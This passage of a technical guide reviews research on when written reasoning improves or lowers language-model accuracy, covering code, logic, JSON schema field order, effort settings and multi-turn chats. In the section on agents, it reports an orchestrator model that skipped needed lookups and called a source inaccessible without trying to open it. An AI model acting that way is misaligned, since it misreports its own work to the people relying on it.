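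Direct answers were about 30% accurate, 5.1 points higher than chain-of-thought prompting at about 25%. Two methods that used more elaborate reasoning scored 8.0 and 9.6 points below direct answers. On two datasets that allowed anywhere from 3 to 15 examples, the advantage of direct answers grew with the number of examples.

Reasoning lowers accuracy here partly because it puts a few hundred tokens between the examples and the answer. To test the effect of distance alone, Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this text got longer. The researchers also moved a model's written reasoning to before the examples, so that it no longer separated them from the answer. Accuracy improved substantially but stayed below that of direct answers.

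The content of the reasoning also caused errors, since models were worse at working out a rule than at applying one they were given. When the two steps were tested separately on MiniSCAN, one of the artificial-language datasets, models got both right in only 5.3% of cases. With chain-of-thought prompting, they gave the right answer 16.7% of the time, often after writing down a wrong rule. Zheng and colleagues argue that the models' internal computation had captured the pattern despite this. A direct answer relies on that computation alone, so no faulty written rule can interfere with it.

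The researchers tested reasoning models separately, on three of the datasets. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% after long reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model, averaged 26.5% with direct answers. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 18.7%. Reasoning models have since become far better at grid puzzles like these, so the finding is a poor guide to current models. It still matters for anyone who gives an older or smaller model a few examples to imitate and adds "think step by step" out of habit.

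### Verbal arguments

Reasoning usually helps with logic, but it may not help with arguments in ordinary language. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared thinking models with ordinary instruction-tuned models, from the same families where possible. All the models had 3 to 9 billion parameters. The thinking models did better on four of six benchmarks, but on LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, they scored 54.1%, compared with 58.4% for the ordinary models.

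Another model, GPT-4o, labelled the behaviour in each response. On LogiQA2, it labelled 34.2% of the ordinary models' responses as skipping necessary steps, compared with 20.3% of the thinking models' responses. Nyandwi and colleagues propose that these shortcuts worked because the questions reward quick recognition of an argument's structure. When their reasoning contained at least one error, the thinking models still reached the right answer 11.1% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the ordinary models. In mathematics, the thinking models recovered from errors more often, at 40.8% compared with 17.8%. This may be because a calculation mistake tends to produce a result that looks wrong, while a misread argument can still seem plausible.

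The ordinary models also wrote out steps, so the comparison suggests only that less reasoning can be better for such questions. Sprague and colleagues did test direct answers on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam, and found that reasoning made almost no difference.

### Writing programs

Prompting small models to reason step by step doesn't always help with programming the way it does with mathematics. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) added the comment "Think step by step" to 164 Python problems. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters solved 64.6% of them without the comment and 49.4% with it. The 7-billion-parameter version barely changed, from 84.1% to 83.5%, and the 14-billion-parameter version gained a statistically insignificant 2.4 points.

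The comment made the smallest model's responses longer, and the share that hit the 512-token limit rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. None of the cut-off programs worked, but the extra cut-offs affected only about 8% of responses, so they can explain at most 8 of the 15 lost points. Accuracy also fell among the responses that finished. The researchers suggest that the model interpreted the comment as an instruction to explain itself, and that the explanation competed with the code. Before instruction tuning, the same model gained 13.4 points from the comment. The comment had no significant effect on DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, another small model.

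Larger models have mixed results on specialized code. *IndustryCode* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 579 sub-problems from production code in fields such as finance, mining and aerospace, and tests six models on it in thinking and non-thinking versions. The table shows accuracy on the sub-problems, averaged over four programming languages.

| Accuracy (%) | Without thinking | With thinking | Change |
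|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 | 45.1 | 53.6 | +8.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 40.8 | 47.0 | +6.2 |
| Doubao-1.6 | 24.4 | 27.7 | +3.3 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 49.3 | 50.1 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 55.9 | 49.3 | −6.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 46.8 | 37.6 | −9.2 |

Zeng and colleagues report an average gain of about 4.7 points for the models that benefited, but the average across all six models is 0.5 points. Some of the gains are doubtful because the scores weight each language equally, although Stata accounts for only 3 of the 125 larger problems from which the sub-problems come. With thinking, Doubao-1.6 went from 0% to 33.3% in Stata and from 46.4% to 15.7% in MATLAB. Leaving out Stata turns its overall gain of 3.3 points into a loss of nearly 7.

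Turning thinking on also changed how Doubao-1.6 failed. Reasoning failures fell from 11.8% to 0.8%, but misinterpretations of the problem rose from 15.0% to 30.4%, and context confusion, where explanatory text ends up in the code, rose from 1.9% to 29.2%. In one example, the model began a C++ program with a description of a vegetation index but didn't mark it as a comment, so the program could not compile.

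The paper doesn't state whether these percentages are shares of errors or of all outputs. It describes them as a distribution of failure modes, which suggests shares of errors, but the six categories add up to only 43.0% without thinking and 84.1% with it. They don't fit well as shares of all outputs either, because the thinking version failed on only about 72% of the sub-problems, going by the averages in the table. The figures are evidence that thinking changed how Doubao-1.6 failed, but we can't tell from them how many programs thinking fixed or broke.

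### When reasoning replaces an action

An agent is a model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. Reasoning can lead it to skip a call it needed. Żywot and colleagues studied a system in which one Qwen3 model, the orchestrator, plans the work and passes parts of it to helper models. With thinking on, the orchestrator sometimes settled on an answer in its reasoning without looking anything up. In other cases it searched to confirm what it had already concluded, or dismissed a source as inaccessible without trying to open it. The researchers describe individual cases but don't report how common they were.

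Thinking generally improved the orchestrator's accuracy. When all the models had 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 23.0% on GAIA and from 20.0% to 55.0% on AIME. On AIME, the orchestrator stopped calling tools, which did no harm because it could solve those problems by reasoning alone. Skipping a tool call matters when the answer depends on information outside the model, such as today's exchange rate or the contents of a spreadsheet.

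Thinking was much less useful in the helpers, which carry out narrow tasks that the orchestrator has already defined. Turning it on only in the helpers raised GAIA accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered GPQA accuracy by 0.5 points. It also added 6.1 seconds per query. Thinking in the orchestrator added 0.6 seconds, where better planning avoided some later calls.

### Errors that reasoning leaves in place

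Reasoning may start from the wrong information. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem had a second version with an added passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. The models received both versions with and without a request for a complete explanation. Five runs of each combination produced 45,402 scored responses.

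The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but they lost nearly as many points as the others.

| Accuracy (%) | Without red herring | With red herring | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 models that reason by default | 66.5 | 55.1 | 11.4 |
| 16 models that can reason but don't by default | 54.9 | 42.1 | 12.8 |
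| 5 models with no reasoning mode | 44.3 | 30.4 | 13.9 |

The differences between the three losses are small enough to be due to chance. Relative to their starting accuracy, the models that reason by default lost about 17% of their correct answers, compared with 31% for those with no reasoning mode, but other differences between the models could explain that gap. When the same models were asked for an explanation, their accuracy rose by 6.2 points on average, but the loss caused by the red herring didn't shrink.

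Misled responses are hard to spot because the models mostly argued coherently for the wrong answer. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the red herring cut the share of responses with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the share whose answer followed from the reasoning shown fell only from 85.9% to 84.6%. The damage was greatest on the problems the models had rated easiest, at 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 on those they had rated hardest. Repeating a question can sometimes expose the error, because models that reason by default changed their answers slightly more often when the red herring was present, but models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

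A related weakness appears when a model weighs several sources. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the percentage of customers a company retains. One source sometimes reported a statistic that could not be right. In the retention example, it gave a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400. For a rate near 75%, the width should be about

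2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points, so the reported interval was nearly 60 times too narrow.

When shown this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, each of the six models identified the flaw in at least 95% of cases. They did much worse on some of the other false statistics, particularly one from marketing. In the message thread, the impossible numbers still made the source more persuasive. Averaged over all the scenarios, adding impossible numbers to a plausible description of the method had about 74% of the effect of adding valid ones.

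The models' written reasoning seldom corrected this. In the retention example, the three Claude models questioned the impossible statistic in 15% to 29% of their reasoning traces. In 48% to 77% of those traces, they still endorsed the source. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called an interval of 48.97% to 49.03% suspicious, then estimated 52–55%, much closer to the suspect source's 49% than to the other sources' figure of about 82%.

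Prompts did not solve the problem either. A general instruction to think carefully and evaluate all sources had almost no effect. A checklist that named the exact statistical checks made some models rely less on the false numbers, but also less on valid ones. Pradhan and Goley did not compare the same model with reasoning on and off, so reasoning may still help somewhat. A separate request to check each source's statistics in isolation looks more promising, at least for flaws that a model can detect. However, all six models also criticized valid claims when asked for a review.

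### Judging a task beforehand

The table is a starting point for deciding whether to use written reasoning for a task. Many of the results come from older or smaller models, so for anything important it is worth testing a sample of one's own questions with and without it. The choice is harder in a system that receives a mixture of requests, because it has to be made for each one.

| Feature of the task | Better starting choice | Evidence |
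|---|---|---|
| Calculation or symbol manipulation with intermediate results | Reasoning | Sprague and colleagues: average gains of 12 to 14 points |
| Common sense, or reading comprehension without calculation | Direct answer | Sprague and colleagues: little or no gain |
| Difficult science questions, where average accuracy matters | Reasoning | Meincke and colleagues: gains of up to 13.5% in models without built-in reasoning |
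| Easy questions that need the same right answer every time | Direct answer, after a test with repeated runs | Meincke and colleagues: fewer perfect records for three of five models |
| A rule to infer from examples, with a model that has no built-in reasoning | Direct answer | Zheng and colleagues: direct answers ahead by 5.1 points |
| Recognizing the structure of a verbal argument | Little or no reasoning | Nyandwi and colleagues: ordinary models ahead by 4.3 points |
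| Short programs from a very small instruction-tuned model | Direct answer | Ghoshal and colleagues: a 15.2-point loss at 1.5 billion parameters, none of significance at 7 billion |
| Specialized industrial code | Test both | Zeng and colleagues: four models gained and two lost |
| Planning work that involves tools | Reasoning, with a check that the model made the necessary calls | Żywot and colleagues: GAIA accuracy up from 12.7% to 23.0% |
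| A problem that may contain irrelevant material | Reasoning, after removing what is irrelevant | Akimitsu: similar losses with and without a reasoning mode |
| Sources whose statistics may be wrong | Reasoning, with a separate check of each source | Pradhan and Goley: models often endorsed figures they had questioned |

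## Prompts and output formats that suppress or restore reasoning

Some requests leave a model no room to reason, even on tasks where it needs to. This is often unintentional. A developer asks for only a number so that a program can store it, or a user asks for a short reply, and the model leaves out the steps that would have made its answer correct.

### Requests that rule out written reasoning

An instruction such as "answer only" is the most obvious way to suppress reasoning, and it can lower accuracy, as in the Wharton tests. Asking for a single letter or number has much the same effect. Examples that show only answers can also suppress reasoning without any instruction, as the sample did in the apple problem. Kurt observes in *Say What You Mean* that models seem to learn the structure of a reply from the examples in a prompt. A developer who pastes in five questions with only their answers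 is therefore likely to get only an answer to the sixth.

Style instructions can also lead a model to answer before it reasons. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Using a ten-line prompt with an instruction to work through the situation, task, action and result, the model was right in all 100 trials of a verification run. Jo then put the same instruction in an interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines. The model got 0 of 20 right with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The longer prompt included the instruction "lead with specifics", and one reply began "Short answer: Walk." before correctly working out that the car had to be at the car wash. Jo tested only one question, and the prompts differed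 in many ways, so we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy came from stating the conclusion first.

A length limit in the prompt can make a model skip reasoning steps, and Anthropic withdrew one of its own word limits in April 2026. A limit in the software cuts off any reply that exceeds it, sometimes before the answer. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to solve hard competition problems in a long, detailed format. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49% of the replies hit the limit and accuracy was 52.5%. With 8,192 tokens, 2% hit the limit and accuracy rose to 84.0%.

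Developers also use function calling, in which the model writes the inputs for a function that a program then runs. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to reply with a function call, it solved 10% of the problems, compared with 60% in free text. The calls had a median length of 328 tokens, but the model could not reason freely before writing them. When the call was optional, GPT-4o mini mostly did not call the function and solved 57%.

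### The order of fields in a JSON schema

Programs often require replies in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. A schema lists the fields and the kind of value each may hold. If the schema puts the answer field first, the model has to answer before it explains, even though the reply contains a full explanation.

Take a problem that Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, use as an illustration. Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times that for overtime, and she works 45 hours. A correct reply with the answer first might be:

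```
{"answer": 460,
 "explanation": "40 × 10 = 400. Overtime pays 12 an hour. 5 × 12 = 60. 400 + 60 = 460."}
```

With the schema reversed, it becomes:

```
{"explanation": "40 × 10 = 400. Overtime pays 12 an hour. 5 × 12 = 60. 400 + 60 = 460.",
 "answer": 460}
```

The two replies contain the same words, but the model generates them under different conditions. The table assumes each number is a single token.

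| Order | Text the model has written so far | What the next forward pass must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | {"answer": | 460, from the question alone |
| Answer first | … 460, "explanation": "40 × 10 = | 400, with the answer already fixed |
| Explanation first | {"explanation": "40 × 10 = | 400 |
| Explanation first | … Overtime pays | 12 |
| Explanation first | … 5 × 12 = | 60 |
| Explanation first | … 400 + 60 = | 460 |
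| Explanation first | … "answer": | 460, copied from the line above |

In the answer-first version, one pass has to do the work of all four calculations. Many services also enforce the schema through constrained decoding, which gives every token that would break the format a probability of zero. If the answer must be a number, the model can't begin with "First, work out the regular pay", however likely it was to do so in free text. In symbols, the two orders are

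answer first: p(answer | question) · p(explanation | question, answer)

explanation first: p(explanation | question) · p(answer | question, explanation)

Suppose the model wrongly writes 450, which is 45 × 10. It then writes the explanation with 450 already in its input. It may write false arithmetic that leads to 450, or it may arrive at 460 and contradict the answer field. In both cases, a program that reads only the answer field gets 450.

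Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs*, tested both orders of reasoning and answer with GPT-4o on a small set of reasoning puzzles, running each three times. GPT-4o scored 46.7% with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first. The confidence intervals overlap, but the difference was significant in a paired comparison of the two versions on the same questions.

Developers can also get the wrong order by accident. Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, found that Google's Python software for Gemini sorted fields alphabetically, which put "answer" before "reasoning" whatever the schema specified. Renaming "answer" to "solution" restored the order and removed a double-digit loss in accuracy. Developers in the forum thread *Output order in structured outputs* prefixed the names with letters, as in "a_reasoning". A later version of the software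 seems to have fixed the problem. The order should matter less for models that reason before writing the JSON, an argument that *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?* also mentions.

### The dispute over structured output

Field order explains some of the evidence in the dispute over whether structured output makes models reason worse. Tam and colleagues compared free text with JSON and two similar formats. When the prompt included a JSON schema, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 76.0% to 49.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 75.1% to 48.9% for Llama 3 8B, but barely changed for Gemini 1.5 Flash. On a task that required joining the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason in every reply it gave in JSON mode, a setting meant to produce valid JSON. That result, at least, reflects the effect of answering before reasoning as much as the effect of JSON. On classification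 tasks, such as choosing among 49 diagnoses, JSON mode did about as well as free text or better.

Kurt's article is a reply from .txt, a company that works on structured generation and so has an interest in the outcome. Kurt argues that the prompts were unequal. One JSON prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool or mention JSON. Kurt gave Llama 3 8B a better prompt for the last-letter task, with a description of the fields and an example that put the reasoning first. The model scored 73% when it was free to depart from the format and 77% when the software enforced it. Scores were also higher with enforcement on the other two tasks, by 1 and 3 points.

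In Castillo's rerun with Gemini 1.5 Flash, JSON with the reasoning field first did as well as free text when the schema was only in the prompt. When the schema was enforced, JSON did worse in five of six comparisons. The largest gap was on a task of tracking shuffled objects, where JSON scored 86.2% and free text scored 97.2%.

Larger studies in 2026 measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles in four formats, each with a reasoning field before the answer. Asking the six open-weight models, which anyone can download, for a format lowered their accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on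 average when the prompt only asked for the format. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points in mathematics when the software enforced XML, another format with named fields, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a proof that enforcement alone does no harm under certain conditions. Let x be the prompt, R the written reasoning and y* the correct answer in the required format. Then

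p(y* | x, R) with enforcement = p(y* | x, R) without it ÷ Z*

where Z* multiplies together, for each token of the correct answer, the share of probability that falls on permitted tokens. Z* can't exceed 1, so enforcement can't lower the chance of the correct answer. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and malformed text 0.1, blocking the malformed text raises the 0.8 to 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89. In experiments with the same prompt and format, restricting the answer to valid values (exactly four letters, for example) raised accuracy by as much as 17.4%.

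The proof holds R fixed, so it covers the step from finished reasoning to answer but not formats that shorten the reasoning or leave it out. This partly reconciles the two sides, because enforcing a format at the beginning of a reply can do harm even if enforcing it at the end does not.

### Separating format from lost reasoning

Fan tested four schemas on the same problems. The first had only an answer field, the second added a single field for reasoning, and the third asked for structured steps. The fourth also required fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step. The table shows accuracy on 100 of the hardest problems in MATH.

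| Accuracy (%) | Free text | Answer only | One reasoning field | Structured steps | Full schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

The difference is clearest for GPT-4o, which scored 17.0% with the answer-only schema and 58.7% with the schema that added a reasoning field, slightly above its free-text score. Both schemas are JSON, so most of the loss under the answer-only schema came from missing reasoning. The other three models lost surprisingly little. Fan requested these formats only through the prompt, so those models may have written their steps before the JSON object.

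The full schema lowered accuracy even though it had plenty of room for reasoning. For Haiku, the main cause was the token limit. GPT-4o mini never reached the limit, and quadrupling it raised the score only from 34% to 36%. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o mini scored 53.7% with an equally detailed prompt that asked for ordinary prose and 34.3% with the full schema, so the format itself seems to lower this model's accuracy by about 19 points. Sonnet's 93.0% is less reliable than it looks because two later runs gave 60% and 63%, a drop Fan attributes to changes in the service.

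A reasoning field also doesn't guarantee as much reasoning as free text. In about 110,000 pairs of replies, Lee and colleagues found that the structured reply was shorter 71% of the time, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often when the format made the reply much shorter, but also when it made the reply much longer, so lost reasoning only partly explains the errors.

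*The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that formatting takes up a larger share of the capacity of models with under 3 billion parameters, and warns that they can give wrong answers that still fit the schema. Larger models have this problem too. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested four models that turn customers' requests into orders. Switching from a prompt to a JSON schema changed the share of correct orders by between −1.7 and +4.3 points, and only the smallest model's 2-point gain was statistically significant. Qwen3-30B got about 31% of orders right with either method.

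Asking for JSON can also turn thinking off. At least one hosting service does this unless the request explicitly turns thinking on, because combining the two can produce invalid JSON. A developer who adds a schema to a working request may see accuracy fall and blame the format rather than the loss of reasoning.

### Answer options that invite justification

Reasoning before the answer helps less if the model uses it to justify an answer it has been shown. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, using questions about theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe or want. In one benchmark, HiToM, characters move objects and sometimes deceive each other. A model might have to work out where one character thinks another believes a pumpkin is, choosing from a long list of containers.

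Removing the list of answer options raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 54.9% to 69.1%, and that of Qwen3-8B with thinking on from 48.1% to 62.9%. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. In the failures the researchers examined, the reasoning models often went through the options looking for reasons to pick one, instead of following the story to its end. Without options, the same model followed the events in order.

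The token limit may account for some of this gain. The researchers capped replies at 2,048 tokens where they could, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at that length. Some of those replies may have hit the limit while the model was still comparing options. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it scored 70.6%, which would also fit that explanation.

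Gong and colleagues then had models reason before seeing the answer options. Combined with a rule that ended overlong reasoning, this improved results on HiToM but not on two other benchmarks. Those benchmarks ask more open questions, such as why one child smiles at another, and a model that reasons without the options can settle on a plausible answer that isn't listed. Hiding the options is therefore worth trying when the answer follows from the material, as in a calculation or a question about a contract, but it requires splitting the request in two and can make answers to open questions worse.

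### Tasks that arrive in pieces

In a conversation, a model can also answer before it has the necessary information. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban et al. (2025) split 600 tasks into short pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, so a model that answers at this point will say three hours. In the next turn, the user adds that 2 melt every 15 minutes, which leaves a net 12 an hour and makes the correct answer five hours.

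Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39% lower on average when a task was split over several turns than when the models received it all at once. The models often filled in missing details with assumptions, offered a full solution too early, and then kept relying on it after new information had made it wrong. They kept 95.1% of their original performance when they got all the pieces together as a list, so the split wording didn't cause the drop. Splitting a task over just two turns was enough to lower performance in the two models tested on this point.

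Written reasoning didn't prevent models from getting lost in multi-turn conversations. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and Laban and Hayashi found that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the problem to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and say their method significantly narrows that gap.

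Under both accounts, the simplest remedy for a user is to put everything into one message in a new conversation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the pieces came one at a time. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every turn raised that to 65.3%, and a single recap at the end raised it to 76.6%. With all the pieces in one list from the start, it scored 90.9%. The tests used 2025 models and a simulated user, so the size of the effect may differ today, but copying everything into a new message takes only a minute.

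### Repairs and their costs

The first fix to try is removing whatever prevented the reasoning, such as an "answer only" instruction, a set of examples that show only answers, or a tight length limit. In a structured reply, this means adding one reasoning field before the answer and dropping fields that nobody will use. The model then generates more tokens and takes longer to reply. Checking a few raw replies will show whether the reasoning field comes before the answer.

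If the model has a thinking block, turning it on lets the model reason before the format applies, so the schema can contain only the answer. Lee and colleagues found that thinking significantly improved accuracy in 43 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 11, mostly on logic puzzles. It did not restore the writing quality lost when models answered in LaTeX, a typesetting format. Thinking can use thousands of tokens per request, so a reasoning field is better for easy tasks.

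A model without a thinking block can reason in free text and add the JSON at the end of the same reply. In Fan's tests, a prompt that asked for thinking first and formatting second recovered 80% of what Claude Haiku 4.5 had lost under the full schema and 87% of what GPT-4o mini had lost. Developers who run their own models can enforce the switch from free text to the required format. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets a model write freely until it produces a trigger token, after which the software enforces the format. In the paper's tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens to a reply.

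The most resource-intensive repair uses two calls, one to solve the problem and one to convert the solution into the required format. It roughly doubles the number of tokens and adds a second wait. It is also the safest, since Lee and colleagues found a significant improvement in 42 of 72 comparisons and a significant loss in only 2. Small models may gain most. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), writing a free draft first raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 15.2% to 39.0%, counting only answers that were both correct and in valid JSON. The conversion can introduce errors, as Tam and colleagues saw with Llama 3 8B.

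"Think step by step" still works on many models that don't reason by default. On HiToM, Gong and colleagues found that such a prompt raised DeepSeek-V3 from 66.5% to 72.3%, and Qwen3-32B with thinking off from 52.5% to 64.7%. The Wharton tests showed that it does little for models that already reason, except make them slower. It also can't help if the output format has no place for the steps before the answer. The JSON prompt that Kurt criticizes told the model to "think step by step before answering", but made the answer the first field of the reply. Even when the format leaves room, the phrase can lower accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues forced replies to begin with "Let's think step by step", most models did better on GSM8K and on the 2026 AIME, but Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.6% on the AIME.

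## Reasoning modes and effort settings

Many models also have a reasoning setting that is separate from the prompt's wording. It turns the thinking block on or off in a hybrid model, and sets an effort level in most newer commercial models. Where developers have explained how these settings work, the settings mostly change the text that the model continues, which limits how much control they give.

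### How a hybrid model switches modes

A language model continues a single text, so software must first join the messages of a conversation into one. The software uses a chat template, which puts a marker before each message to show who wrote it and ends with the marker that opens the model's turn. In thinking mode, Qwen3 then opens a thinking block, writes its reasoning, closes the block and answers.

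The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two ways to turn thinking off. A user can type the tag /no_think in a message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Qwen3's training included tagged requests followed by an empty thinking block and an answer, so the model learned to write the empty block itself. If a conversation contains several tags, the last one counts. A developer can instead set a template parameter called enable_thinking to False. The template then writes the empty block before the model generates anything, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) shows. In symbols, the model draws its response from

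thinking on: p(response | prompt)

thinking off: p(response | prompt, empty thinking block)

The tag works only if the model follows it, while the parameter closes the reasoning block before the model can write in it. With either one, the model can still write reasoning steps in the visible answer.

According to DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4's Non-think mode uses only the closing marker, as DwarfStar does. Think High opens a reasoning block and fills it, and Think Max does the same but adds a special system prompt. The two higher modes therefore differ at least partly in their written instructions.

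### The same weights with thinking on and off

Qwen3's developers tested their largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, in both modes. The table shows some of the scores from the *Qwen3 Technical Report*.

| Benchmark | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 24.7 | 81.5 | +56.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.1 | 85.7 | +45.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 37.7 | 80.3 | +42.6 |
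| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 35.3 | 70.7 | +35.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 62.9 | 71.1 | +8.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.2 | 98.0 | +6.8 |
| BFCL v3 (function calling) | 68.0 | 70.8 | +2.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.2 | 83.4 | +0.2 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 96.1 | 95.6 | −0.5 |

Thinking helped most with hard mathematics, logic puzzles and programming, and made almost no difference to following instructions or answering open-ended requests. The programming gap is partly due to the prompts, because the developers instructed the model to return only the program when thinking was off and removed that restriction for thinking mode.

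The model with thinking off probably still wrote out its steps on math problems. It scored 91.2% on MATH-500, while the Qwen 2.5 model in Kurtulush's tests got fewer than half of even the shortest MATH problems right when it could give only the result. The 6.8-point gain on MATH-500 from turning thinking on is therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy a model loses when it answers without writing any steps.

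DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, scores higher when it reasons more. Its model card, as reposted by AlphaNeural, gives 82.9% on MMLU-Pro in Non-think mode, 87.1% in Think High and 87.5% in Think Max. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, the scores were 45.0%, 46.2% and 57.9%. The 12-point gain from Think High to Think Max is surprising because such questions need little calculation. Perhaps long reasoning gives the model more chances to recall a fact or reject a wrong one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the context window also differed by mode in these tests, at 8K, 128K and 384K tokens.

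Thinking can also lower a small model's score. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models, which accept images. Thinking raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score from 53.4% to 67.0% but lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's from 58.6% to 54.0%. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 49.0% without thinking and 51.0% with it, so neither mode was much use on this test. Its other scores without thinking match those of a model that always gives the same one of two possible answers.

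### What an effort level does and does not promise

OpenAI's effort levels are none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, though each model supports only some of them. Within a level, the models use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones. Anthropic has five levels, from low to max. Its service inserts the level into the prompt, so it is more like an instruction than a budget.

Changing the effort level in the middle of a conversation can raise costs, because it changes the prompt and so prevents the service from reusing work it cached (stored) from earlier requests. In Anthropic's example, switching from medium to low meant that the service could not reuse 3,546 cached tokens.

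Even at the xhigh and max effort settings, a Claude model can skip its thinking block. According to Anthropic, a model that uses tools usually does most of its thinking right after the user's message, and may do none when it is only handling a tool's result. Suppose an agent plans carefully how to reconcile some invoices, and the third invoice it opens contradicts the first. It may choose its next action without any written reasoning, even though resolving the contradiction is the hardest part of the task.

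Models also tend to reason less as a conversation gets longer. A user may get a well-reasoned reply to the first message and an answer with no prior reasoning to the thirtieth, without having changed any settings. If a later question is difficult, it makes sense to ask for careful thinking in that message or to start a new conversation with the necessary material.

A model may also lack its reasoning from earlier turns. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that the model keeps its reasoning throughout a task with tools but discards it in ordinary chat when the user sends a new message. The previous version discarded it in both cases and had to reconstruct its progress. OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 also leave out reasoning from earlier turns by default, while GPT-5.6 includes it where it is available. Switching to a different model family always drops it. If an answer depends on an intermediate result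 from several messages ago, it is safer to have that result in the visible text.

According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the effort level in this coding tool affects not only reasoning but also how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it continues before checking in with the user. At a lower level, the model is more likely to ask for context than to use tokens finding it. Lowering the level to reduce reasoning may therefore also reduce testing, and if the results get worse, the missing tests could be the cause.

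A developer can set a firm limit on total output tokens, but this doesn't make the model plan a shorter solution. The limit covers thinking as well as the answer, so a response can run out of tokens before producing any visible text, and the developer still pays for it. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. Anthropic warns that a limit chosen for responses without thinking is often too small once the model starts thinking about hard requests.

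### Current rules and defaults

Reasoning often can't be turned off in the strongest models, but it can in some cheaper ones. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, and OpenAI's reasoning guide.

| Model | Can a developer turn reasoning off? | Default effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | High |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Medium |
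| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | Medium |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Medium |

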